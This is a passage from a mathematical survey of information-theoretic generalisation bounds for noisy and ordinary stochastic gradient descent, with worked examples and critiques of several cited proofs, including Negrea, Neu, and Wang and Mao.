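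$$\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)]\lesssim\frac{\eta}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{bn}\sum_{t=1}^TV_t}.$$

This bound replaces the $L^2$ in the bound of Pensia and colleagues with $V_t/b$. In the worked example with 50,000 examples, 10,000 steps, $\eta=\sigma$ and a gradient cap of 10, the older bound was 2.2. If the gradient variance is 100, the most this cap allows, the new bound is still 2.2 for batches of one, but it falls to 0.20 for batches of 128 and to 0.01 for full-batch training. The new bound requires no limit on the step size, unlike the $1/n$ bounds of Mou and colleagues and of Li and colleagues.

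Negrea and colleagues derive a different bound, of order $\frac{\eta}{\sigma n}\sum_t\sqrt{V_t}$. They use the facts that most terms in the sum are zero when batches are small and that the square root of a sum never exceeds the sum of the square roots. If the variance stays constant, this bound is smaller than the previous bound until training has gone through the data once.

In full-batch training, holding out half the examples and forecasting from the rest gives a bound only $\sqrt2$ times as large as holding out one. If all but one are held out, the forecast is so poor that the bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.

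### What this does to the case for a norm penalty

Negrea and colleagues call earlier bounds' dependence on the squared gradient norm "spurious". With a small change, the proof of Pensia and colleagues gives a bound that depends on the mean squared batch gradient norm along the path, which is $\|\bar g\|^2+V/b$. The forecast removes $\|\bar g\|^2$ and leaves $V/b$. So a penalty on the full-batch norm reduces the same term of the older bound that the better proof removes without a penalty.

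In the earlier problem with training set −2 and 2, the mean squared gradient norm is 10,004 at $w=100$ and 4 at $w=0$. But at both points, predicting one example's gradient from the other's gives an error of 4. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.4$, a single-example step on the held-out example therefore contributes 0.5 nats at either point.

In large networks, removing the full-batch norm may change the bound very little. In the image classifiers that Aach and colleagues measured, removing it lowers the sum by just over 1 per cent at a batch size of 128, so the older path-based bound was already almost entirely a bound on variance.

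A penalty on each example's own gradient norm acts on the variance, since the average of $\|g_i\|^2$ is $\|\bar g\|^2+V$. But it also changes the updates, and the theorem applies to the updates actually made. In the two-example problem, adding $\frac\lambda2\|g_i\|^2$ to each example's loss multiplies every gradient by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the step's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.125 nats. The penalty cannot offset this increase by moving $w$, because no value of $w$ has a lower variance. In a network, the penalty might offset it if training moves to a region where the examples' gradients agree much better, but the theorem does not establish that this will happen.

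### A guarantee for single runs

The bounds above limit the average gap over many training runs. In *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior*, Luo, Luo and Li use a similar forecast to prove a bound that holds with high probability. They study gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGLD with the full training set as its batch. The forecast uses the average gradient of a random subset of $m$ training examples. Training does not depend on which subset is chosen, so the subset's average gradient is usually close to the average over all examples, and the squared forecast error falls roughly like $1/m$.

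With half the examples in the subset, their bound on the error on new data is a constant multiple of the training error on the other half, plus terms of order

$$\frac1n+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}L_t^2.$$

Here $L_t$ is the length of the longest single-example gradient at the current parameters. It appears because the proof must bound how much the average can change when one example in the subset is replaced. The final bound therefore depends on gradient size again, although the forecast error is a difference between gradients. Unlike the cap $L$, $L_t$ depends only on the parameters that training visits, so a penalty that leads training towards small gradients for every example could lower it. The theorem also allows clipped gradients in the update, and clipping limits $L_t$ directly.

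In the worked example with $L_t=10$ throughout, the bound for a full-batch run is about 1.9 times the training error plus 0.02, with 90 per cent confidence. The corresponding theorem for SGLD has an extra term with a factor of $1/(bn)$ in place of $1/n^2$, so at a fixed batch size that term shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. With batches of 128, the added part is about 1.6, so the bound is vacuous. The sum stops growing if gradient norms stay bounded, the noise stays constant and the step size decays like $1/t$, a schedule few practitioners use.

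### The shape of the gradient and of the noise

The variance $V$ sums how much the gradients vary in each direction of parameter space, so two networks with equal $V$ can still leak different amounts of information if the gradients of one vary mainly in a few directions.

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Generalization Ability of Deep Learning Algorithms*, account for this with the covariance matrix $C_t$ of the batch gradient, whose diagonal entries sum to the batch gradient's variance. For noise of equal strength in every direction, they prove

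$$I(W;S)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\frac12\log\det\Big(I_d+\frac{\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}C_t\Big).$$

Suppose a network has a million parameters and the total variance of the gradient step is 100 times the noise variance of one coordinate. If the variance spreads evenly over all directions, the limit for that step is 50 nats. If it lies in a single direction, the limit is 2.3 nats, because the limit for one direction grows more and more slowly as its variance rises. When the total variance is only 0.01 times the noise variance of one coordinate, its distribution across directions hardly matters, and both limits are about 0.005 nats.

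The formula also changes how much a reduction in variance lowers the bound. Halving the variance in the strong single direction lowers this bound by about 15 per cent, from 2.3 to 2.0 nats, whereas the bound based on $V$ would fall by half. A covariance matrix for a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Dong and colleagues also prove that one can treat each layer separately. This gives a somewhat larger bound, but it is still tighter than the one based on total variance.

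The variance of the injected noise can also differ between directions. In *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) look for the noise covariance that minimises an information-theoretic bound while keeping training loss low. Without the requirement on training loss, unlimited noise would minimise the bound. For a smooth loss, their bound on the expected loss after one step depends on the noise covariance only through its trace, the total variance over all directions, so they fix the trace and vary how the variance is divided among directions.

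If the directions do not interact, the information at one step is proportional to $\sum_i v_i/s_i$, where $v_i$ is the gradient variance in direction $i$ and $s_i$ is the noise variance there. For a fixed total $\sum_i s_i$, this is smallest when $s_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_i}$. In matrix form, the optimal noise covariance is proportional to the square root of the expected gradient covariance.

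With gradient variances of 100 and 1 and a total noise variance of 2, equal noise in the two directions gives $\frac12\sum_i v_i/s_i=50.5$. The optimal noise has ten times as much variance in the first direction as in the second, which lowers the value to 30.25.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues take their result as support for the belief that the batch noise of SGD helps generalisation more than equal noise in every direction, but the formula supports this only in part. Batch noise has a covariance proportional to the gradient covariance, not to its square root. Injected noise of that shape would have variances in the ratio 100 to 1, and the value would be 50.5, the same as for equal noise. The two shapes give equal values in any number of dimensions, as long as the gradients vary in each of them, and the best shape lies between the two.

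Their experiment trained a four-layer network with 11,330 parameters on 10,000 small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was about ten million times the 500th largest, so the gradients varied mostly in a small subspace. Noise with the square-root shape gave a smaller generalisation gap than noise that was equal in every direction, even though the total variance was the same and the training losses were almost identical. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters in this network. SGD's generalisation gap was closer to the gap under square-root noise.

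The theorem itself covers a narrower case, in which the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence is reversed, the best forecast is chosen one step at a time, and the noise covariance can depend on the parameters but not on the training set. If the forecast instead uses fixed noise that is equal in every direction, the optimal noise is still stronger where the gradients vary more, but the square-root rule no longer holds exactly.

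### Information that training reveals twice

All these bounds add up contributions from individual steps. If an early step reveals that an example belongs to the training set and a later step reveals the same fact, the sum counts that information twice.

Conditional mutual information, which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed in 2020, can correct this. Its definition uses $n$ pairs of examples. A fair coin flip decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information, $I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)$, measures how much the trained parameters $W$ reveal about the coin flips $U$ to someone who knows the pairs $\tilde Z$. It cannot exceed $n\log2$, even when the ordinary mutual information is infinite.

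Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, prove that it is never larger than $I(W;S)$. The training set depends only on the pairs and the coin flips, so the chain rule gives

$$I(W;S)=I(W;\tilde Z)+I(W;U\mid\tilde Z),$$

and the first term on the right cannot be negative. The corresponding gap bound for a loss between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{2I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)/n}$. For the same amount of information, this is twice the bound of Xu and Raginsky, so the standard form is an improvement only if the conditional quantity is less than a quarter of the ordinary one.

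For the algorithm that stores 100 identity numbers and coin-flip labels, ordinary mutual information grows without limit as the range of identity numbers grows. Its conditional mutual information is 69 nats, because the stored list identifies the chosen member of each pair. The resulting bound is 1.18, which is finite but still vacuous.

For full-batch Langevin training, Haghifam and colleagues apply the idea to one pair at a time. The forecast of each step uses the other $n-1$ training examples and a weighted average of the gradients of the pair's two members. At the start, both members have weight one half. After each step, the proof compares how well each member would explain the path so far and shifts weight towards the better explanation. If $\zeta_t$ is the difference between the two members' gradients and $e_t$ the weight on the wrong one, the bound is

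$$\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)]\le\frac{\eta}{\sigma n}\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[e_t^2\|\zeta_t\|^2\big]},$$

where the inner expectation averages over the path for given data. Once the path has identified the right member, $e_t$ is near zero and further steps add almost nothing, even if their gradients are large. If the weights never move from one half, the bound is about $\sqrt2$ times that of Negrea and colleagues, because the difference between two independent gradients has twice the variance of one.

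The correction depends on the amount of noise. On average, the evidence for the right member grows by $\eta^2\|\zeta_t\|^2/(2\sigma^2n^2)$ nats per step. In the worked example with a gradient variance of 100, this is about $4\times10^{-8}$ nats, so 10,000 steps reveal practically nothing about which member took part. In an experiment by Haghifam and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images, where the gradient differences were large, the squared error of the weights fell almost to zero after about 600 steps and the bound levelled off. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the weights for a convolutional network were only slightly better than guesses, and their bound stayed close to the earlier one.

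The result complicates the argument for reducing gradient variance. Larger gradient differences add more to the bound at first, but they also make the example identifiable sooner, after which they add nothing more. A penalty that shrinks the differences therefore makes each early term smaller but lets terms accumulate for longer. The penalty still lowers the bound when noise is heavy, but it could raise or lower the bound when noise is light.

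### Information that later noise destroys

The sums also include information that the final parameters no longer contain. Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, treat each update as sending a signal through a noisy channel. An example used at step $t$ influences the final parameters only through the channels that follow, each of which blurs the signal further.

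Their proof assumes that training uses each example only once, that gradients are no longer than $K$, and that a projection keeps the parameters inside a region of diameter $D$. Before the noise enters, the updated parameters then lie in a region no more than $A=D+2\eta K$ across. Consider its two most distant points. After Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the two resulting distributions still overlap, and the overlap limits how well anyone could tell the starting points apart. Each later step multiplies the remaining information by at most

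$$\delta=1-2\bar\Phi\Big(\frac{A}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$.

If $A$ is twice the noise level, $\delta$ is 0.68, and ten further steps leave at most 2 per cent of the information. But this guaranteed loss shrinks very quickly as the region grows. With $\sigma=0.01$ and a region 0.1 across, the formula guarantees a loss of only 0.6 per cent of the information over 10,000 steps, and real networks move much further than 0.1. The factor is a worst case over all pairs of starting distributions, so the actual loss may be far greater, but the theorem cannot prove this at realistic noise levels.

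For SGLD that reuses its data, Wang, Gao and Calmon obtain a bound without the decay factor. The factor disappears because their theorem holds for any output computed from the path, including the complete list of parameters, and later noise cannot remove information from a list that still contains the earlier values. If the batches are fixed in advance, a simplified version of the bound is $R\frac\eta\sigma\sqrt{\sum_tV_t/(bn)}$, the same form as the one derived above from the forecast of Negrea and colleagues. Two different proofs thus replace squared gradient size with variance, although in this one the variance is taken over the random draw of the data and the parameters rather than within one training set.

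In their experiments, training continued until the networks classified every training example correctly, and the gradient variance became negligible as training converged. When a network fits every example so well that each gradient is close to zero, the full-batch gradient norm and the variance are also close to zero. Penalising one may then coincide with a reduction in the other, although neither theorem proves that the penalty caused the reduction.

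Wang, Gao and Calmon point out an apparent conflict between their channel bound and the conditional bound of Haghifam and colleagues. Early steps contribute most to the conditional bound, because later steps repeat what they revealed, but least to the channel bound, because later noise obscures it. The bounds differ because the conditional bound limits the information in the whole training path, which retains everything the early steps revealed, while the channel bound limits only the information in the final parameters. Reusing an example can restore information that noise removed from those parameters, so the proof of the channel bound allows each example to be used only once.

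Dong and colleagues found signs of such forgetting in a small regression task with ten inputs and 100 training examples. They repeated the training 100 times and estimated how much information the current parameters contained about the training set. The estimate rose quickly to a peak and then fell, as the actual gap did, while the sum of the information from individual steps kept rising. The values are approximate because the researchers used a smoothed version of entropy and left out a correction they cannot compute. But the opposite trends suggest the growth of the usual bounds during long training comes partly from the method of proof.

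### Bounds that stop growing with training time

If the gradient variance and the noise stay constant, a sum over steps grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, so the bound on the generalisation gap grows like $\sqrt T$ and eventually becomes vacuous, however large the training set is. Shrinking the step size fast enough prevents this, but some practitioners keep it constant or raise it periodically to escape poor regions of the loss.

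Tyler Farghly and Patrick Rebeschini removed the growth in 2021. As Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, describe it, the earlier proof follows only the current distribution of the parameters instead of the whole path. It assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and dissipative:

$$\nabla_w\ell(w,z)\cdot w\ge a\|w\|^2-c\quad\text{for some constants } a,c>0.$$

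A gradient step taken far from the origin then points back towards it. An ordinary penalty on the squared size of the weights often has this effect. The two assumptions stop runs on different datasets from drifting apart indefinitely, because the pull towards the origin confines the runs and the noise mixes them.

For a fixed batch size and a long run, Farghly and Rebeschini's bound has order $\frac{1}{n\sqrt\eta}+\sqrt\eta$. A larger training set reduces only the first term, while a smaller step size reduces the second but increases the first. The best step size is of order $1/n$, which gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$. For losses with a bounded rate of change and training with weight decay, they also prove a version without the inverse step size.

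Futami and Fujisawa avoid the inverse step size under smoothness and dissipativity. They compare the parameter distributions that SGLD produces from two independent training sets, $S$ and $S'$. The expected KL divergence $K_t$ between these distributions after $t$ steps is an upper limit on the mutual information. They show that it obeys a recursion of the form

$$K_t\le e^{-\eta/(4\beta c)}K_{t-1}+\eta\,(G+c'),$$

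where $G$ limits the difference between the gradients on the two datasets, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants of the problem. Each step adds a little divergence and removes a fraction of what has already accumulated. The total approaches a ceiling instead of growing forever, and the gap bound has order $\sqrt{\min(\eta T,1)/n}$. The theorem also requires a Gaussian starting point, a sufficiently small step size, an inverse temperature above a threshold and, for a test loss that differs from the training loss, the usual sub-Gaussian condition. If the two losses are the same, smoothness and dissipativity already limit extreme values enough for a similar bound.

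The ceiling can be very high. For a non-convex loss between 0 and $C$ with an added weight penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, Futami and Fujisawa give a decay rate proportional to $\lambda e^{-8\beta C}$. With $C=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=10$, the accumulated divergence takes about $2\times10^{35}$ units of training time (each $1/\eta$ steps) to fall by a factor of $e$. No real run lasts long enough for the bound to level off. The bound is useful only at much smaller values of $\beta$, where the noise is heavy, or for losses on which training mixes faster than in this worst case.

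For general dissipative losses, the constant $c'$ also stays in the bound when the gradients on the two datasets agree perfectly, so even a penalty that removed all gradient disagreement could not bring the bound to zero. The constant disappears if the loss is strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least some $r>0$ in every direction. In the limit of very small steps, Futami and Fujisawa's differential inequality then gives

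$$K_T\le\frac\beta2\int_0^Te^{-r(T-t)/4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F_S(W_t)-\nabla F_{S'}(W_t)\|^2\,dt.$$

With $r=1$, a gradient difference 20 time units before the end has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an equal difference at the end. Mou and colleagues' bound for training with weight decay also gives old steps less weight, but it adds up gradient norms. The full-batch norm has no direct role in the present bound. For this bound to be small, the difference between the gradients that two independent training sets would produce must be small late in training.

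## Proofs for ordinary SGD, where no noise is injected

The information-theoretic bounds for SGLD divide by the noise level $\sigma$, so they give no guarantee for ordinary SGD, where $\sigma=0$. One way around this is to add noise only in the proof, without changing the algorithm, and another is to treat the randomness of the batches as if it were injected noise. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the step size and small gradients.

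### Why the information becomes infinite

Suppose the training examples are numbers from a bounded continuous distribution with variance $v$, and the loss is $\frac12(w-z)^2$. One full-batch step of size 1 moves $w$ from any starting point to the average of the training examples, and the expected generalisation gap is $v/n$. Because the step is deterministic and the data are continuous, $I(W;S)$ is infinite. The bound from Xu and Raginsky's inequality is therefore infinite too, even though the algorithm hardly overfits.

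Choosing batches at random does not make the mutual information between the output and the training set finite. From a given starting point and training set, $T$ steps can follow only finitely many sequences of batches and so reach only finitely many outputs, while the outputs over all training sets fill a continuous range. A random starting point can make the information finite, but training gradually erases the starting point's effect. With steps of size 0.1 in this problem, full-batch training keeps only 0.003 per cent of the starting value after 100 steps. The information then grows by about 0.1 nats with every further step, although the generalisation gap stays close to $v/n$.

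### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave the SGD path $W_0,\dots,W_T$ as it is and define a second path beside it:

$$\widetilde W_t=\widetilde W_{t-1}-\eta\,g_{B_t}(W_{t-1})+\sigma\xi_t,\qquad \widetilde W_0=W_0.$$

This second process is used only in the proof. It computes gradients at the real parameters $W_{t-1}$, whereas SGLD computes them at the noisy parameters. The virtual noise therefore never affects a later gradient, and $\widetilde W_t=W_t+\Delta_t$, where $\Delta_t$ is Gaussian with variance $t\sigma^2$ in each coordinate.

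Let $\rho_S=F_S(W_T+\Delta_T)-F_S(W_T)$ be the rise in training loss when the accumulated noise perturbs the final parameters, and $\rho_\mu$ the corresponding rise in population loss. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W_T)-F_S(W_T)]=\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(\widetilde W_T)-F_S(\widetilde W_T)]+\mathbb{E}[\rho_S-\rho_\mu].$$

The first part on the right is the gap of the noisy parameters. These parameters contain a finite amount of information, so Xu and Raginsky's inequality bounds the gap. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, call this bound the trajectory term because it adds up information along the training path, and they call the size of the second part the flatness term.

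"Flatness" describes the second part only loosely, since the term is the difference between how much the perturbation raises the training loss and how much it raises the population loss. If both rise equally, the term is zero even at a sharp minimum. If the noise is so strong that the perturbed network performs at chance, with the same loss $c$ on old and new data, the training loss rises by $c-F_S(W_T)$ and the population loss by $c-F_\mu(W_T)$. These rises differ by exactly the generalisation gap that the theorem is supposed to bound, so the bound becomes circular.

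More virtual noise makes the trajectory term smaller and usually makes the flatness term larger. With SGLD, the user must choose the noise before training, and that noise harms the model. The virtual-noise bound holds for every fixed $\sigma$, so the choice of $\sigma$ changes the value of the bound but not the trained network. However, $\sigma$ must not be chosen based on the results of a particular run.

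### Gradient deviation and gradient sensitivity

To limit the information in $\widetilde W_T$, Neu and colleagues compare the noisy path with that of an independent run on other data. Even if the two noisy paths agree up to some step, their next gradients can differ for two reasons. The runs use different batches, and the virtual noise hides different real parameters behind the same noisy position. The theorem has one quantity for each reason:

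$$U_t=\|g_{B_t}(W_{t-1})-\nabla F_\mu(W_{t-1})\|^2,\qquad \Gamma_t=\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\|\nabla F_\mu(W_{t-1}+\Delta_{t-1})-\nabla F_\mu(W_{t-1})\|^2.$$

$U_t$ measures how far the batch gradient lies from the population gradient, and $\Gamma_t$, the gradient sensitivity, measures how much the population gradient changes under the accumulated noise. The bound is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W_T)-F_S(W_T)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{8R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta^2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[U_t+\Gamma_t]}+\big|\mathbb{E}[\rho_S-\rho_\mu]\big|.$$

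(The paper's theorem has 4 in place of 8, but its proof gives 8, and so does Wang and Mao's restatement.)

During the first pass over the data, each batch contains examples not yet used in training, and the mean of $U_t$ is the population variance of the per-example gradient, divided by $b$. In later passes, the parameters have already adapted to the examples in the batch. If a network fits the training data so well that every example's gradient is zero, $U_t$ equals the squared length of the population gradient. A penalty on training gradients is also zero at such a point, so it cannot reduce $U_t$ further.

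The sensitivity term is harder to control. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, $\Gamma_t$ is at most $M^2d\sigma^2(t-1)$. The bound divides this by $\sigma^2$, so the noise level cancels and no choice of virtual noise lowers this worst-case value. In the earlier worked example with a million parameters and $M=1$, the sensitivity term alone adds about 450 to the bound in the worst case, while the largest possible gap is 1.

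For smooth losses and a single pass over the data, Neu and colleagues derive a bound of order $n^{-1/3}$ for small batches with $\eta$ proportional to $1/n$, and one of order $n^{-1/2}$ for batches of about $\sqrt n$ examples with $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. In both cases the number of steps times the step size stays constant as the dataset grows. With small batches and the classic step size of order $1/\sqrt n$, the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows, although other proofs give order $1/\sqrt n$ for convex losses. Neu and colleagues call the work a first step and doubt that anyone could prove matching lower bounds. They add that it does not explain why SGD would find paths on which these quantities are small.

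### Removing the sensitivity term

Wang and Mao keep the same virtual path but drop the comparison with a second run. They return to the entropy argument of Pensia and colleagues and subtract a fixed vector $c_t$ from the gradient, which does not change how much information the step contains. A natural choice for $c_t$ is the average gradient at step $t$ over all training sets and runs. The mean squared length of what remains, including the noise, is $\eta^2J_t+d\sigma^2$, where

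$$J_t=\mathbb{E}\|g_{B_t}(W_{t-1})-c_t\|^2$$

is the gradient dispersion. The entropy argument then shows that the step reveals at most

$$\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{\eta^2J_t}{d\sigma^2}\Big)\le\frac{\eta^2J_t}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats, and the trajectory term becomes $R\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_tJ_t/n}$. The sensitivity $\Gamma_t$ has gone.

In return, the dispersion $J_t$ includes differences between runs as well as between examples. When SGD draws batches with replacement, $J_t$ is the expected gradient variance divided by $b$, plus the mean squared distance of the full-batch gradient from $c_t$. Full-batch gradients that are the same in every run add nothing to the second term. But runs from different random starting points can have full-batch gradients in different directions, so subtracting $c_t$ may remove little of their length. The full-batch norm therefore has some effect on this bound,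 but not on the bound of Negrea and colleagues.

Wang and Mao also give a weaker version with $c_t=0$, in which the mean squared batch gradient norm replaces the dispersion. This version supports a norm penalty most directly. But in image classifiers like those of Aach and colleagues, the mean squared norm is almost entirely variance at ordinary batch sizes, so a penalty on the full-batch norm would change it little unless the variance also fell.

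### The best amount of virtual noise

Wang and Mao next turn the flatness term into a measure of curvature. They assume that the perturbation does not lower the population loss on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\rho_\mu]\ge0$ and dropping it can only increase the bound. They then expand the training loss around the final parameters. The first-order part averages to zero because the noise is symmetric, and the second-order part gives

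$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_S]\approx\frac{T\sigma^2}{2}\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the expected trace of the Hessian at the end of training, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

With constant step size and noise, the bound has the form

$$\frac{\sqrt A}{\sigma}+B\sigma^2,\qquad A=\frac{R^2\eta^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^TJ_t,\qquad B=\frac{T\tau}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $\sqrt A=2B\sigma^3$. At the best noise level, the trajectory term $\sqrt A/\sigma$ therefore equals $2B\sigma^2$, exactly twice the flatness term. The total is $3B\sigma^2$, and substituting $\sigma=(\sqrt A/2B)^{1/3}$ turns this into

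$$\frac32(2AB)^{1/3}=\frac32\left(\frac{R^2\eta^2T}{n}\,\tau\sum_{t=1}^TJ_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

This is Wang and Mao's cube-root bound. It no longer contains the virtual noise.

In the worked example, a gradient variance of 100 and batches of 128 give a dispersion of about 0.78 if the full-batch gradients do not differ between runs. The bound is then 0.51 for a trace of 1 and 2.4 for a trace of 100. In the second case, the best virtual noise raises the training loss by 0.79, according to the second-order expansion. For a loss that cannot exceed 1, a rise this large is well outside the range where the expansion is reliable. The theorem states an inequality, but its proof relies on this approximation. The bound also increases with the full curvature of the training loss, even when the population loss has the same curvature and the original flatness term would be zero.

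For a linear model with squared loss and inputs of length 1, the trace is 1, and each example's squared gradient norm is twice its loss. Wang and Mao can therefore replace the dispersion with the loss along the training path, so the bound is smaller for a model that fits the data early. They prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, when SGD trains only that layer. In this case the trace equals the fraction of hidden units that are active at the end of training, so the bound is smaller when fewer units are active and does not grow directly with the number of parameters.

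### What the cube-root bound implies for the step size

The formula seems to favour small steps, since halving $\eta$ and changing nothing else lowers the bound by 37 per cent. But the model then covers less distance in the same number of steps and may fit the data worse. If $\bar J$ is the average dispersion over the run, the expression inside the cube root is

$$\frac{R^2}{n}\,(\eta T)^2\,\bar J\,\tau.$$

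The step size appears only in the product $\eta T$, the total training time. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves this factor unchanged. The step size then matters only through its effect on the dispersion and the curvature, which the theorem takes as given.

Larger steps can lead to lower curvature. On a quadratic loss, full-batch gradient descent moves away from the minimum in any direction with curvature above $2/\eta$. This threshold is 200 for $\eta=0.01$ and 20 for $\eta=0.1$. If the whole trace fell in the same proportion while $\eta T$ and $\bar J$ stayed constant, raising the step size tenfold would cut the bound by more than half. But the threshold applies to the most curved direction, and larger steps may increase the dispersion. When Wang and Mao varied the step size in networks, the trajectory and flatness terms moved in opposite directions.

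The cube root also weakens the effect of a penalty, since halving the dispersion or the trace lowers the bound by only 21 per cent. A full-batch gradient penalty is zero at every minimum, flat or sharp, so it does not measure the trace. Wang and Mao propose penalising the rise in loss under random perturbations of the parameters, which targets the flatness term directly.

If the step size, dispersion, trace and number of passes stay fixed while the dataset grows, $T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound grows like $n^{1/3}$. The bound can shrink with more data only if $T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, or if the dispersion or the curvature falls.

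### Batch noise in the role of injected noise

Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, follow a different route. They write each SGD step as a full-batch step plus batch noise, and replace the batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance $C_t$:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla F_S(W_{t-1})+\eta\,C_t^{1/2}\xi_t.$$

This update is a discrete version of a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous motion with a deterministic drift and random noise. When $n$ is much larger than $b$, $C_t$ is $1/b$ times the covariance of the per-example gradients. Because the update now contains Gaussian noise, the methods for SGLD apply without a virtual path.

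The step size $\eta$ cancels in this bound, as an example with two training sets, $\{-2, 2\}$ and $\{-1, 3\}$, shows. With loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$, the full-batch gradients at any $w$ differ by 1, and the gradient variance is 4 for both sets. With single-example batches, the step for each set is a Gaussian with variance $4\eta^2$, and the two centres are $\eta$ apart. The KL divergence between them is 0.125 nats whatever the step size, because the distance between the centres and the standard deviation are both proportional to $\eta$. Taking twice as many steps of half the size therefore doubles the total in this bound, whereas it leaves the cube-root bound unchanged.

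Shrinking all the gradients does not help either. If both losses are multiplied by one half, the centres are half as far apart and the noise has half the standard deviation, and the divergence is still 0.125 nats. Wang and Mao's first trajectory theorem has the same property. It limits the information from one step by

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[d\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\|\nabla F_S-c\|^2+\operatorname{tr}C_t\big]}{d}-\log\det C_t\right]$$

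for any reference vector $c$ that does not depend on the training set. (The paper uses the diagonal entries of $C_t$ in the last term, which gives the same value only if the matrix is diagonal.) Wang and Mao set $c=0$ and take the result as support for clipping and gradient penalties, since the gradient norm then appears in the first term. But if a penalty scales every gradient by the same factor, the two terms change by equal amounts and the bound stays the same. It falls only if the full-batch gradient shrinks relative to the batch noise.

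Their second theorem compares $C_t$ with the covariance of gradients on fresh data. If the two are equal apart from the factor $1/b$, the step adds nothing to the bound. If the gradient coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 4 on fresh data and 1 on the training data, the step adds 0.69 nats per parameter. A penalty that makes gradients agree only on the training examples would therefore raise this bound. However, the formula assumes that the training set is independent of the current parameters, which is exactly true only at the first step.

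Both theorems require $C_t$ to be positive definite, so the batch noise must have variance in every direction of parameter space. The gradients of $n$ examples vary in at most $n-1$ directions, so a network with more parameters than training examples always violates this condition. Wang and Mao suggest restricting the analysis to a smaller subspace in which training effectively takes place, but they do not develop the theory of that subspace. The argument also does not bound the difference between the generalisation gap of SGD and that of its Gaussian approximation. Earlier theorems show that the two processes have similar distributions when steps are small, and Wang and Mao found similar performance when they trained two kinds of image classifier with each process.

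To avoid a sum over steps, they also study where training settles. Near a minimum, they approximate the loss by a quadratic function and the final parameters by a Gaussian around the minimum. If the Hessian equals the per-example gradient covariance and the step size is far below $2$ divided by the largest curvature, the variance in each direction is $\eta/(2b)$. For a loss between 0 and 1, comparing the minimum for the full training set with the minimum after the removal of one example gives a gap bound of roughly

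$$\sqrt{\frac{b}{2\eta}}\times\text{distance between the two minima}.$$

Here larger steps and smaller batches lower the bound, because they spread the final parameters more widely and make the influence of one example harder to detect. With $\eta=0.01$ and $b=128$, the bound is 80 times the distance that the minimum moves when an example is removed, so a bound of 0.1 requires a distance of at most 0.00125. The gradient norm does not appear in the bound. If the distance falls like $1/n$, so does the bound, but the proof also assumes that the runs with and without the example settle with the same spread around their minima.

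### Perturbing only the current parameters

The virtual noise of Neu and colleagues accumulates, which is why the factor $T$ appears in the flatness term. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, add fresh noise to the real parameters at each step and discard it before the next, so the final perturbation has variance $\sigma^2$ instead of $T\sigma^2$. For a loss of absolute value at most $c_0$, they state a trajectory term of order

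$$\frac{c_0c_1}{n}\,\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt T,$$

where $c_1$ limits a conditional average of the difference between one example's gradient and its mean. If the trace of the Hessian also stays bounded, choosing $\sigma$ of order $n^{-1/3}$ gives a total bound of order $n^{-2/3}$. That rate holds the number of steps fixed. With a fixed number of passes over the data, the best rate from the same formula is $n^{-1/3}$.

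The proof wrongly treats the noise from the previous step as independent of the data even when the noisy parameters are known. Subtracting that noise from the noisy parameters gives the real parameters, which depend on the data. Suppose SGD takes $T$ full-batch steps on a linear loss, and two training sets give gradients that differ by $\delta$. Their final parameters then lie $T\eta\delta$ apart, and the divergence after the noise is $T^2\eta^2\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The proof's sum is at most $T\eta^2\delta^2/\sigma^2$, which is 50 times too small after 100 steps. The $1/n$ trajectory term and the $n^{-2/3}$ rate therefore remain unproved. Xiong and colleagues also state bounds for clipped SGD in which the clipping threshold replaces the assumption on gradients, but those proofs use the same independence assumption.

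### Virtual noise that depends on the training history

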